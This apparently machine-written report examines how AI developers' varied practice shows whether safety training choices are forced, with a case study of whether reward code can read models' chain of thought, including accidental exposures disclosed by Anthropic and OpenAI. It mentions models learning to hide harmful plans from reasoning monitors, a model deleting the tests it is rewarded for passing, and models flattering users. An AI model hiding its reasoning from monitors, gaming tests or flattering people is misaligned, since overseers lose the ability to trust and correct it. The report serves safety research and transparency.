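# What the range of AI developers' practice shows about which safety training choices are forced

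## The question and the training it concerns

Companies that build large AI models train them to behave safely as well as to be useful, and their methods partly overlap. A developer worried about biological weapons, for instance, may remove papers on dangerous viruses from the text its model learns from, or leave the papers in and train the model to refuse certain questions about them. Either decision is a safety training choice, meaning a decision about how to train a model that is meant to affect how safely it behaves.

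People often judge whether a safety training choice was forced by looking at what existing developers do. Some people conclude that a practice is optional because some developers do without it, which is the inference from difference. Others conclude that a practice is forced because every developer follows it, which is the inference from agreement.

In this report, a safety training choice is "forced" if nobody can get a stated result without it at a stated level of capability. Otherwise, it is optional. A forced choice is necessary for the result but may not be sufficient. A claim that a practice is forced is therefore incomplete without a result and a capability level. The evidence for such claims usually comes from the observed range, which is the set of ways existing developers are known to make the choice. That range may be much narrower than the set of ways that would work.

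If even one developer gets the same result without a practice, at the same level of capability, then the practice is not forced. But even if every developer used it, that would not prove it is forced, because they may use it out of habit, because they copied one another, or because the law requires it.

Engineers, regulators and researchers all need the answer. An engineer who hears that an expensive practice is unavoidable has to decide whether to adopt it or look for an alternative. A regulator deciding what to require can err by mandating an optional method or by leaving a forced one to each company's discretion. The regulator also cannot simply adopt the industry's standard, because best practices for technical safeguards do not yet exist and developers' approaches vary widely, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that more than 100 independent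 experts wrote for policymakers. A researcher's interest may be more theoretical. Present models sometimes flatter their users, and a researcher may want to know whether any model trained on human approval must do so or only those trained the way companies train them today.

### Learning to predict text

A language model is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable numerical parameters called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Since it writes an answer one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is a product:

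π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here π stands for the model, and each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens already written. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat all later training as a way of changing which of these sequences the model is likely to produce. On that view, safety training makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, rather than installing a rule as a programmer would.

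The first and longest stage is pretraining. Developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the later stages, gives an example from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied the right name, but then ran on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, answered in two sentences and stopped.

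Developers face their first safety training choice before pretraining, when they collect and clean the data. They can filter out material that would teach dangerous skills, but they must then decide how broadly to filter and how much useful knowledge to lose. Separating harmful material from useful material is hard because the same virology paper may help both a vaccine laboratory and someone who wants to cause harm.

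### Shaping conduct

All training after a model has learned to predict text is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer gathers example requests with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers by the same next-token method. Lambert puts the number of examples at roughly 10,000 for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the early standard. The safety choice at this stage is how the example answers should handle harmful requests, such as with a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, or help with the harmless part. The answers may be written by people or by another model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and the "teacher" model can belong to a different company.

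Examples alone go only so far, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People can, however, usually say which of two answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback exploits this. The developer has the model produce several answers to each prompt, and human annotators compare them. From the comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that scores outputs so that another model can be trained towards high scores. The main model then generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. The quantity they maximised has, in simplified form, two terms:

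average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The score from the reward model is r(x, y). The second term penalizes drift, which is how far the model π has moved from π_ref, the model at the start of this stage. β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates what people want, so a model trained only to raise the score can end up with answers that score well but are not good.

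Developers make many safety choices when they define the reward, r. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) lists the main ones as questions to put to any developer: which objectives the training should serve and who picked them, which objective takes priority when two conflict, how the company selects and instructs its annotators, and which prompts they see. The standard example of a conflict is between being helpful and avoiding harm. A developer can ask annotators to weigh both in one judgment or train a separate reward model for each, as Meta did for Llama 2.

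Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers also use models as judges. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a set of principles once, a model rates its own outputs against them, and developers use the ratings for reinforcement learning. *Training Pipeline*, a set of course slides from Calvin University, notes that AI feedback costs less than human feedback but carries over the biases of the model that gives it. Choosing between human and AI judges for each kind of request is itself a safety training choice.

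Some tasks can be graded without judgments of taste, because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks in place of a reward model. Developers use it mainly to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. The method also has its own failures, which can include a model deleting the tests it is rewarded for passing.

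When a model writes out a chain of thought, its developer can reward only the final answer or also score the steps that lead to it, a choice that developers of earlier models did not face. Scoring the steps may be the more careful policy for teaching mathematics. But humans and monitoring programs can also check the chain of thought for signs of a harmful plan, and a model trained to write innocent-looking reasoning might learn to keep those signs out of the text without giving up the plan. A developer who cares about monitoring may therefore decide to leave the reasoning unscored.

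Two further techniques aim directly at safety. In adversarial training, the developer creates attacks, such as a forbidden request in Morse code or one split into harmless-looking pieces, and trains the model to handle them properly. In unlearning, the developer tries to suppress a dangerous skill the model has already acquired. Unlearning and filtering pretraining data serve much the same purpose, so a developer that omits one may be relying on the other.

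### Written specifications and changing recipes

Much of this training now refers to a specification of conduct, a document that sets out in ordinary prose how a model should behave. Some of these documents are long. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, a study that audits models against them, divides Anthropic's into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197. Developers use the documents in post-training in more than one way. Character training aims at general traits. In deliberative alignment, the developer has a model generate chains of thought and answers that fit the desired policy, then trains on a curated selection of them.

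A specification describes the behaviour a developer wants, not the training used to produce it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and explains that it leaves out the exact training recipe because the recipe may change while the desired behaviour does not. A developer therefore makes at least two choices, what to ask of the model and how to teach it, and two companies with similar specifications may train their models quite differently.

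The stages vary in number and order. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change from InstructGPT's three-step sequence to recipes in which reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks is central, as in DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025. In 2026 more developers, though not all, began to train several specialist models, such as one for mathematics and another for coding, and then train a single general model to match the relevant specialist token by token on text that the general model has written. The same safety training choice can therefore appear at different points in two recipes, or only in the training of one specialist, so the absence of a familiar stage does not show that a developer omits the practice.

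Some safeguards are not part of training. A company can filter what goes into a model and what comes out, monitor how customers use it, or confine it to a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot act on the outside world. These safeguards are relevant here because a filter may achieve a result that another company gets by training. Whether the company using the filter counts as achieving that result without the training depends on whether the stated result applies to the model alone or to the whole product.

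### The developers

Filters and monitors work only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can train it further, including in ways that remove its safety behaviour. Customers can use a closed model only through services that its developer controls or licenses.

As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models closed, while Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Mistral and Amazon have published the weights of major models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also counts Meta and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, among the leading companies. These companies' models differ in capability at any given time. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that on 3 December the highest-scoring open-weight model, Moonshot's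 Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

### The steps of the inference

Reasoning from the observed range to a verdict on a particular choice takes eight steps, and each guards against one mistake.

1. State the claim in full, with the result and the level of capability. Otherwise two people can argue over whether a practice is forced while they have different results in mind.

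2. Establish what each developer does. The danger is to take a published intention for a practice, or a company's silence for proof that it does nothing.

3. Where developers differ, check that the one without the practice gets the stated result. A developer that lacks both the practice and the result is no counterexample.

4. Where all developers agree, look for other explanations, such as low cost or customer demand, before settling on necessity. Unanimity is easily mistaken for proof.

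5. Count only independent cases, meaning developers that did not copy the choice from one another, learn it from one another or adopt it under a common rule. Five companies that follow one original supply one piece of evidence, and it is a mistake to count it five times.

6. Allow for developers that failed, withdrew or never started. Looking only at companies that lasted invites survivor selection: a practice can seem universal merely because the firms that did without it ran out of money for some other reason.

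7. Where possible, run an ablation, an experiment that leaves out one ingredient, keeps the rest and measures the difference. This prevents the error of crediting a practice with a result that the other ingredients would have produced anyway.

8. Ask whether the verdict will hold for more capable models. A choice may be optional up to some capability threshold and forced above it, so a verdict reached on today's models can expire.

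## Stating what a choice is supposed to be forced for

A safety training choice is forced if it is necessary for some result, meaning that the result can't occur without it. For example, someone might claim that developers must remove virology papers from the training text for the finished model to score no better than chance on a stated test of virus engineering. The claim must also specify a minimum level of capability, because a very weak model would score at chance whatever its developer did. Developers whose models reach that level fall into four groups, according to whether they removed the papers and whether their models score better than chance.

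| | Choice absent (papers left in) | Choice present (papers removed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Result present** (model scores at chance) | Refutes the claim | Fits the claim |
| **Result absent** (model scores well) | Fits the claim | Fits the claim |

Only a developer in the top left cell refutes the claim. It left the papers in, perhaps suppressed the skill afterwards by unlearning, and its model still scores at chance. In the bottom right cell, a developer removes the papers and its model does well on the test anyway. This shows only that removal is not sufficient, since removal could still be necessary alongside something else. *Chapter 2 Theory*, part of an online guide to a method called Necessary Condition Analysis, accordingly treats this cell as uninformative about necessity. The cell causes the most confusion because people tend to conclude from it that removal is pointless and therefore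 cannot be necessary.

A difference in averages does not show whether a condition is necessary for an outcome. Schneider and Rohlfing, in *Does set-relational causation fit into a potential outcomes framework*, construct two imaginary groups of 20 cases each, half with a condition and half without. In the first group, the outcome occurs in five of the ten cases with the condition and in none of the ten without it. In the second, it occurs in all ten cases with the condition and in five of the ten without it. The condition raises the rate of the outcome by 50 percentage points in both groups, with the same statistical significance, but it is necessary only in the first, where the outcome never occurs without it. So if developers who use a practice have better-behaved models on average, that is a reason to consider the practice but does not show that it is forced.

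### Which developers bear on the claim

A single exception refutes a claim of necessity, so *Chapter 3 Data*, from the same guide, recommends picking a case that has the outcome and checking whether it has the condition. One of its examples is a study in which Fujita and Kusano proposed three necessary conditions for a Japanese prime minister to visit the controversial Yasukuni Shrine: a conservative ruling party, a popular government and a perceived threat from China. Of 22 cabinets between 1986 and 2014, five had a prime minister who visited, and all three conditions held in all five.

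Political scientists disagree about whether the other 17 cabinets are evidence too. Braumoeller and Goertz, in *The Methodology of Necessary Conditions* (2000), tested such claims on cases that had the outcome. According to Schneider's review of *Necessary Conditions* (2003), a book edited by Goertz and Harvey Starr, several contributors gave similar advice, and some would also ignore cases with neither the condition nor the outcome. Seawright, in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation* (2002), argued that every case in a carefully defined population is evidence. When he reanalysed two well-known studies, sampling from all the cases gave more confidence in the hypothesis than sampling only from those with the outcome.

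The disagreement is about what the population of developers would look like if the choice were forced. Suppose the choice is in fact optional and there are 100 developers. Thirty make the choice and get the result, 30 make the choice but don't get the result, 30 do neither, and ten get the result without making the choice. If the choice were forced, that last group could not exist, so we would have to decide which of the other groups its ten members would be in.

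One could keep the number of developers with the result at 40, so that the ten join those who have both. A developer picked at random is then a third more likely to have both if the choice is forced than if it is optional (40 in 100 against 30 in 100). The chance of picking a developer without the result is the same either way, so such a developer is no evidence. One could instead delete the ten and keep the other three groups in proportion, so that each makes up a third of the population instead of 30 per cent. A developer from any of these groups is then about 11 per cent more likely to turn up if the choice is forced, so each one is slight evidence that it is forced. Seawright objected that earlier authors held one of the totals fixed without a general reason to.

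In *Watching Your Posterior* (2002), Braumoeller and Goertz acknowledged and answered a "fundamental critique" of their procedure, and Seawright replied in *What Counts as Evidence* (2002). If the population is all businesses, every bakery supports the claim, because a bakery neither filters virology papers nor has a language model. Seawright insists on a carefully defined population, which excludes such irrelevant cases. For AI, a sensible population is the organisations that had the chips, data and staff to get the result. Within that population, a developer that tried to get the result without the choice and failed seems to be evidence for the claim, because its success would have refuted the claim, though it may have failed for an unrelated reason.

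The other cells also help us judge whether the empty one is empty by chance, as *Chapter 4 Data analysis* explains. Suppose that five of ten developers have the result and eight have made the choice. Even if the choice had nothing to do with the result, both developers without the choice would be among the five without the result about 22 per cent of the time. If only five had made the choice, the same cell would be empty by chance once in 252 times.

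There is less to argue about in how exceptions refute a claim than in how much fitting cases support it, although social scientists often tolerate some exceptions. Schneider and Rohlfing mention a common rule that at least 90 per cent of the relevant cases should fit, and *Analyzing Relationships of Necessity Not Just in Kind But Also in Degree* (Vis and Dul, 2016) cites a suggestion that 5 per cent may be counterexamples. Such allowances suit a claim about what usually happens, but a claim that something cannot be done is refuted by one developer that did it. An apparent exception still needs checking, since a mistake about what a developer did would put the developer in the wrong cell.

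### Four results people have in mind

People who call a choice forced usually mean that a developer must make it to get one of four results: a capable model, commercial survival, compliance with the law, or adequate safety. The same choice can be forced for one result and optional for another. For example, a developer might not need to train on human preferences to build a model that solves equations, but might have to if it wants the public to enjoy talking to its model.

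A capable model is the easiest result to observe, because anyone with access can run a test. But a claim that a choice is forced for capability has to state a score, because a condition may be necessary only above some level. *Chapter 4 Data analysis* illustrates this with a study of 108 salespeople that measured their ambition and sociability. Neither trait was necessary up to 40 per cent of the way from the lowest sales performance to the highest. Only ambition was necessary at 50 and 60 per cent, and both were from 70 per cent upwards.

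Commercial survival is also observable, at least up to the present. If a company is still selling its models after several years without a practice, it did not need that practice to survive that long. But survival depends on customers and rivals as well as on training. If large customers began to require a certificate that only adversarially trained models could get, companies that depend on those customers would be forced to use adversarial training, even though nothing technical had changed. A university or government laboratory could still do without it.

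Compliance works differently because the law may specify the choice. If a statute orders developers to remove certain data, removal is forced for compliance wherever the statute applies, and a lawyer can establish this by reading the text, without counting developers. A company that ignores the order and escapes a fine has not complied, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table and is not a counterexample. The observed range becomes useful when a law sets a goal and leaves the method open. A regulator may then accept that a company met the goal by another method, and that company is a counterexample.

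### Why adequate safety is different

A model is adequately safe, roughly, if the risk of serious harm from it is low enough to justify using it. Nobody can yet confirm that a model meets this standard. People disagree about how low that risk must be, and even if they agreed, the worst failures may be too rare to show up in tests.

Suppose everyone agreed that a model is adequately safe if fewer than one conversation in a million gives real help towards a weapon that could kill thousands. A developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n tests are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about one in 3,300. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million clean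 tests. Those tests would also have to resemble real use, including use by determined attackers, and the model would have to behave the same way in tests as in use.

For adequate safety, then, nobody can fill in the top row of the table. Suppose a developer skips adversarial training and has had no disaster so far. That record doesn't establish that its model is adequately safe, because a dangerous model that has been lucky would have the same record. We therefore can't put the developer in the refuting cell or cite it to show that adversarial training is optional for adequate safety.

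Cases can be added to the bottom row, because a model that does serious harm was evidently not adequately safe. Each time a developer without the practice has a disaster, people can cite it as evidence that the practice is necessary, but no developer's success can count as evidence against that claim. Supporting cases can accumulate for years even though nothing could refute the claim, so the lack of a refutation is a poor reason to believe it.

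One option is to replace adequate safety with a measurable goal, such as refusing 99 per cent of a fixed set of harmful requests. If a developer reaches 99 per cent without the practice, the practice is not forced for that score. It may still be forced for adequate safety, because it may reduce dangers that the test misses.

If a practice is necessary for the score, and the score is necessary for adequate safety, then the practice is necessary for adequate safety. *Chapter 2 Theory* describes such chains and warns that they may fail when the claims concern levels. If the practice is necessary for a score of 99 per cent but adequate safety requires only 90 per cent, the argument doesn't show that adequate safety requires the practice.

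### How the choice is worded

Whether a choice is forced depends as much on how the choice is worded as on how the result is worded. *Chapter 2 Theory* points out that an apple pie needs apples but not green ones, because red ones will do. Training methods can also be described narrowly or broadly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. Another algorithm, direct preference optimisation, trains the model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. If a developer gets the same result with direct preference optimisation, then proximal policy optimisation is not forced, but some training on preferences might still be.

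*Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets* (Goertz and Mahoney, 2004) describes theories with this structure, in which a broad cause can come about through several narrower, interchangeable means. One of its examples is the United States' nuclear deterrent, which rests on aircraft, land-based missiles and submarines. The country could still strike back if an attack destroyed one or even two of these, so it needs at least one of the three but no particular one.

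Broad wording makes a claim harder to refute but less informative. Anyone can protect a claim from each new counterexample by adding "or whatever that developer did". Vis and Dul note that a necessary condition remains necessary when an alternative is added to it. If preference training is forced, then "preference training or a blue logo" is forced too. They recommend leaving out such redundant alternatives. A good test of the wording is whether it matches a decision somebody faces. An engineer choosing an algorithm learns little from the claim that some shaping of conduct is unavoidable, but a regulator deciding whether to name an algorithm in a rule needs to know that only this broad claim holds.

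A counterexample can also justify narrowing who or what the condition applies to. *Chapter 2 Theory* considers the statement that a person must understand English to read the book containing the chapter. Someone could read a translation, so the statement holds only for readers of the original. Similarly, a claim about preference training might hold only for developers that do not copy another company's model. Such a revision is legitimate as long as everyone treats it as a new claim and accepts that the old one was wrong.

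A condition can be necessary for an outcome and still be useless for explaining it. Ragin (2006), in *Set Relations in Social Research*, calls a necessary condition trivial if it is strongly present in most cases, whether or not they have the outcome. For example, nearly all heroin addicts in the United States once drank milk, but so did nearly everyone else. In the simple case, he measures a necessary condition's relevance by the share of cases with the condition that also have the outcome. If 20 developers train on text and two of them get a certain result, the relevance is 2/20, or 0.1, so training on text explains little about which developers get that result.

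Ragin's measure needs careful interpretation when the cases are few and successful. If all 12 developers in a group make a choice and all 12 get the result, the choice's relevance is 1, the maximum, even though no developer has tried to get the result without making that choice.

### Three claims in one remark

"Developers have to train on human feedback" is the kind of remark that people repeat without saying what it is for. "Human feedback" could mean human comparisons of a model's answers, or it could stretch to the written principles in Constitutional AI, where a model does the rating. On the narrower meaning, the remark could stand for any of these claims:

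1. No developer can train a model to score 90 per cent on a named set of competition mathematics problems without using human comparisons at some stage.
2. No company can sell a general chat assistant as capable as GPT-4 to the public for two years without having used human comparisons to train it.
3. No developer can get a model as capable as GPT-4 to give serious help with mass-casualty weapons in fewer than one conversation in a million without using human comparisons.

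The mathematics claim could easily be refuted by developers' practice, because the score is public or easy to obtain and one model that reached it without human comparisons would be enough. Such a model would most likely come from a recipe like that of DeepSeek's R1, which relies mainly on reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, though such a recipe may still include a round of human comparisons to improve the model's tone.

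The claim about selling an assistant could also be refuted, but the evidence is harder to get. Anyone can see that a company has sold its assistant for two years, but the company may never disclose how it trained the model. A company that relied entirely on AI ratings would be a counterexample. If it had instead trained its model on the outputs of a rival's model, and the rival had used human comparisons, it would be a counterexample only if the claim doesn't also cover the rival's training. Whoever makes the claim should settle that beforehand.

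The weapons claim is definite enough that a sufficiently large and realistic set of tests could in principle refute it. The observed range of developers' practice cannot refute it today, because even if a developer is known to have used no human comparisons, nobody knows whether its model fails once in ten million conversations or once in a hundred thousand.

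## Establishing what each developer does

Sorting developers by whether they make a choice requires knowing what each one does, and outsiders rarely get to watch a training run. They work from policies, technical reports and admissions of error, and much goes undisclosed. One choice that can illustrate how to turn this material into data is whether developers let the reward depend on a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Developers may avoid this because the model could learn to hide a harmful plan from monitors without giving it up.

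### Where to draw the line

Developers influence a model's reasoning in several ways, so a comparison of their practice has to specify which ones count. A reward model can score whether the reasoning is harmful. A program can check just its form, such as its length or whether it stays in one language. Before reinforcement learning begins, a developer may remove examples with muddled reasoning from the training data. A model trained on an earlier model's transcripts may also pick up habits that the earlier model learned from its own rewards. If all of these count, nearly every developer shapes the reasoning and there is little variation left to study.

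A narrower definition is more useful. A developer exposes a model's reasoning if anything that scores the quality or conduct of the model's work during reinforcement learning has access to that reasoning. Format checks and the selection of examples don't count, but the record should still mention them because others may define exposure differently. Each entry should cover a single model, because a developer can change its method between models.

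### Statements and silence in 2025

In late 2025, OpenAI was the only one of four large developers of closed models with a clear public position on whether it trained on its models' reasoning. It had told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that it put no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said whether they trained on theirs.

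OpenAI's assurance was narrower than it may sound. A company could let a grader read the reasoning to judge the quality of an answer, without meaning to punish bad thoughts, and still truthfully say that it applied no direct pressure to hide anything. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI uses, also trains a model on selected chains of thought, which shapes the reasoning without using it to compute a reward. The record should therefore keep a developer's exact claim and not broaden it to "does not train on the reasoning".

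Anthropic's silence about whether it trained on the model's reasoning attracted attention because its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was otherwise thorough and even had a section on how faithfully the model reports its reasoning. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had trained on the reasoning and preferred not to admit it, was secretive by habit, or had simply forgotten to mention it. Anthropic soon answered the question in its documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, then left it out again for Opus 4.5. Having just answered the question, the company had little reason to hide the answer, so the second omission probably meant nothing.

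### Published recipes

Developers of open-weight models have often published more about their training, and in two cases the published recipe settles the question.

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It began with supervised fine-tuning on readable chains of thought, made by filtering and tidying the outputs of an earlier model, R1-Zero. It then used reinforcement learning on checkable problems, rewarding correct answers and reasoning that kept to one language. For the third stage, DeepSeek collected new fine-tuning examples and discarded those whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. In the last stage, it used reward models for general requests. The helpfulness model scored only the final output, but the harmlessness model scored the reasoning as well. R1 therefore counts as exposed only because of the harmlessness model, since the language reward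 is a check of form.

MiniMax, another Chinese company, started M1's reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with rewards for correctness and format, and gradually mixed in general tasks scored by a reward model. The reward model had access to the reasoning and favoured length, so M1 learned to write longer reasoning. MiniMax repeatedly detected this and recalibrated the reward model.

Alibaba's description of Qwen3 leaves out whether the reward models in the last stage of training were given the model's reasoning or only its answers. That stage covered 20 kinds of task and was partly meant to match human preferences. Before reinforcement learning, Alibaba had removed examples in which the reasoning showed guesswork, contradicted the answer or made no sense. The reward models may have been given the reasoning too, since Alibaba had a motive to make it presentable. Anyone who runs an open-weight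 model can read its reasoning, and Alibaba has to satisfy Chinese rules on content. DeepSeek was in the same position and did give the reasoning to a reward model. But a motive and one similar company are weak evidence, and Alibaba could have relied on its filtered examples to make the reasoning presentable.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 is hard to classify. Moonshot gave it some training in reasoning but penalised length so heavily that the model writes a paragraph at most. Moonshot fine-tuned the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour before the reasoning training, and used reinforcement learning with AI feedback afterwards. It is unclear whether the AI judge could read the paragraph of reasoning. The length penalty certainly affected the reasoning, but it only checked its form, so it doesn't settle how to classify the model.

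Even a long technical report can leave unclear which parts of a model's output the rewards could depend on, as two more recipes show. Z.ai trained three specialists for GLM-4.5, in reasoning, general chat and agent tasks, and distilled them into one model, but did not make this clear for each stage. Nvidia ended the training of Llama Nemotron with reinforcement learning on preferences, but did not make clear whether the reward model was given the reasoning.

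These recipes all date from 2025 and are evidence about the models they describe. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model of December 2026, needs its own entry. Reusing Kimi K2's entry would be a guess, especially as several developers have reorganised their post-training since 2025.

### When training departs from policy

A developer can have a clear policy and fail to follow it without knowing. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it does not train against the chain of thought, but listed two exceptions. The first, which was deliberate or at least known, was that filters with access to the reasoning helped select some of the supervised fine-tuning data. The second was a technical error that gave reward code, including preference models in some cases, access to the reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts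 at a task). The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes two earlier cases ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). In one, a separate error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in a much smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. In the other, Opus 4's reasoning was exposed to the reward, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. The Opus 4 case differs from the others because there was no settled policy for the training to depart from.

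Anthropic published new estimates in August 2026, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*: 5.1 per cent of episodes for Mythos Preview, 0.2 per cent for Opus 4.6, 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.7, 0.27 per cent for Opus 4.8, and 2.7 per cent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These are lower bounds, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had several times believed it had removed almost all the leaks and then found more. The estimate for Mythos Preview is nevertheless lower than the 8 per cent given in April, possibly because the August figures count only episodes that Anthropic went on to train on.

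Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training tasks. The company froze changes to those tasks for about a month from April, rebuilt the system and added technical safeguards against accidental exposure. According to the trading site Webull, the new controls are meant to bring exposure below 0.1 per cent of episodes, which a record of practice should list as a target, not an achievement.

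OpenAI made a similar disclosure in May 2026, which Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* summarises. During the reinforcement learning of several recent models, some graders, which were language models that scored transcripts for the reward, could see the reasoning. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though it is unclear whether that is a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or only of one portion. OpenAI found the problem when it built a system to detect this kind of training and ran it over past runs. It judged that the exposure probably did little harm to monitoring, and Redwood Research broadly agreed.

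Outsiders had not expected this. In its earlier piece on Anthropic, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning from affecting the reward. Redwood thought so because OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to write down an intention to misbehave, and because it had heard that OpenAI staff were working hard on the problem. Both may well have been true, but neither could reveal a faulty grader that affected a small share of episodes.

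If a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor, that doesn't establish that a grader read the reasoning during training. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Redwood Research points out that this can also happen when a model learns from the outputs of earlier, flawed models, or when rewards on its answers also change how it reasons. A change in behaviour is a reason to ask the developer about its training, because several kinds of training could have caused it.

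The companies could have checked their own practice by sampling what their reward code received. Redwood Research suggested that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error. If 8 per cent of episodes are exposed, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so 100 samples would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of including it. Finding an error of that size with 95 per cent confidence would take at least about 30,000 samples. Automation makes this feasible, because a program can alter the reasoning in an episode, leave the rest alone and check whether the reward changes.

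### Coding the evidence

Five codes are enough to keep these kinds of evidence apart.

- "Documented" means that the developer, or someone with access, has described the training step in enough detail to show what the reward could read.
- "Stated" means that the developer has said whether it exposes the reasoning but has not described the step.
- "Inferred" means that an outsider has worked out the answer from other facts and has written down the premises.
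- "Unknown" means that there is no usable evidence either way.
- "Intended but not carried out" means that the developer had a policy and later found that its training had departed from it.

The first three codes also need a value, exposed or not exposed. The last code is easy to lose, because a coder with only two columns, policy against and policy in favour, will put Anthropic and OpenAI in the first and miss their accidental exposures. A coder who records only whether any exposure took place will group them with MiniMax, which exposed the reasoning deliberately and routinely.

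| Developer and models | Late 2025 | Late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 | Stated, not exposed | Intended but not carried out for some models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking | Assurance to METR; company's scan of past runs |
| Anthropic: Claude | Stated for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5; unknown for Opus 4.5 | Intended but not carried out for Opus 4.6 and several later models | Company's risk reports |
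| Google DeepMind: Gemini | Unknown | Unknown | Silence in late 2025 |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI: Grok | Unknown | Unknown | Silence in late 2025 |
| DeepSeek: R1 | Documented, exposed | Unchanged | Harmlessness reward model read the reasoning |
| MiniMax: M1 | Documented, exposed | Unchanged | Reward model scored the reasoning on general tasks |
| Alibaba: Qwen3 | Inferred, exposed (weak) | Unchanged | Motive, and the similar case of DeepSeek |
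| Moonshot: Kimi K2 | Unknown | Unchanged | Recipe unclear about the AI judge |
| Z.ai: GLM-4.5 | Unknown | Unchanged | Recipe unclear |
| Nvidia: Llama Nemotron | Unknown | Unchanged | Recipe unclear about the preference stage |

The two developers that had said they kept the reasoning away from the reward were both coded differently within a year, though neither had changed its policy. Any entry coded "stated" is therefore provisional. With a date beside it, a later reader can see how long the developer has had to discover a mistake.

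Even careful readers make mistakes when they repeat figures. In its April report, Anthropic gave 8 per cent for Mythos Preview and added that the error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research applied the 8 per cent to all three models in its review of OpenAI's disclosure. The August estimate for Opus 4.6 was 0.2 per cent, one-fortieth of that. Where possible, coders should take each figure from the developer's own document and check whether the developer has since revised it.

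### Reading "unknown" as "absent"

Anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent of the ten developers in the table could be exposing the reasoning on purpose. DeepSeek and MiniMax do, and OpenAI and Anthropic have policies against it. The other six are unknown, counting Alibaba, whose entry is weak. Leaving out those six gives a share of two in four, or 50 per cent. Assuming that none of them exposes the reasoning gives two in ten, which makes the practice look peculiar to two Chinese companies. If all six expose it, the share is eight in ten, and the policies at OpenAI and Anthropic look unusual instead.

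When a coder treats a blank as absence, the direction of the error depends on the column's label. A blank for Google DeepMind under "exposes the reasoning" would mean that the company keeps the reasoning away from the reward, while a blank under "protects the reasoning" would mean that it doesn't.

This mistake does more damage to a claim about what is forced. For example, someone might claim that no developer can match R1's score on a set of mathematics problems without exposing the reasoning. If "unknown" counts as "absent", every developer that has reached the score without disclosing how it trained its model would count as a counterexample, even though it may have exposed the reasoning.

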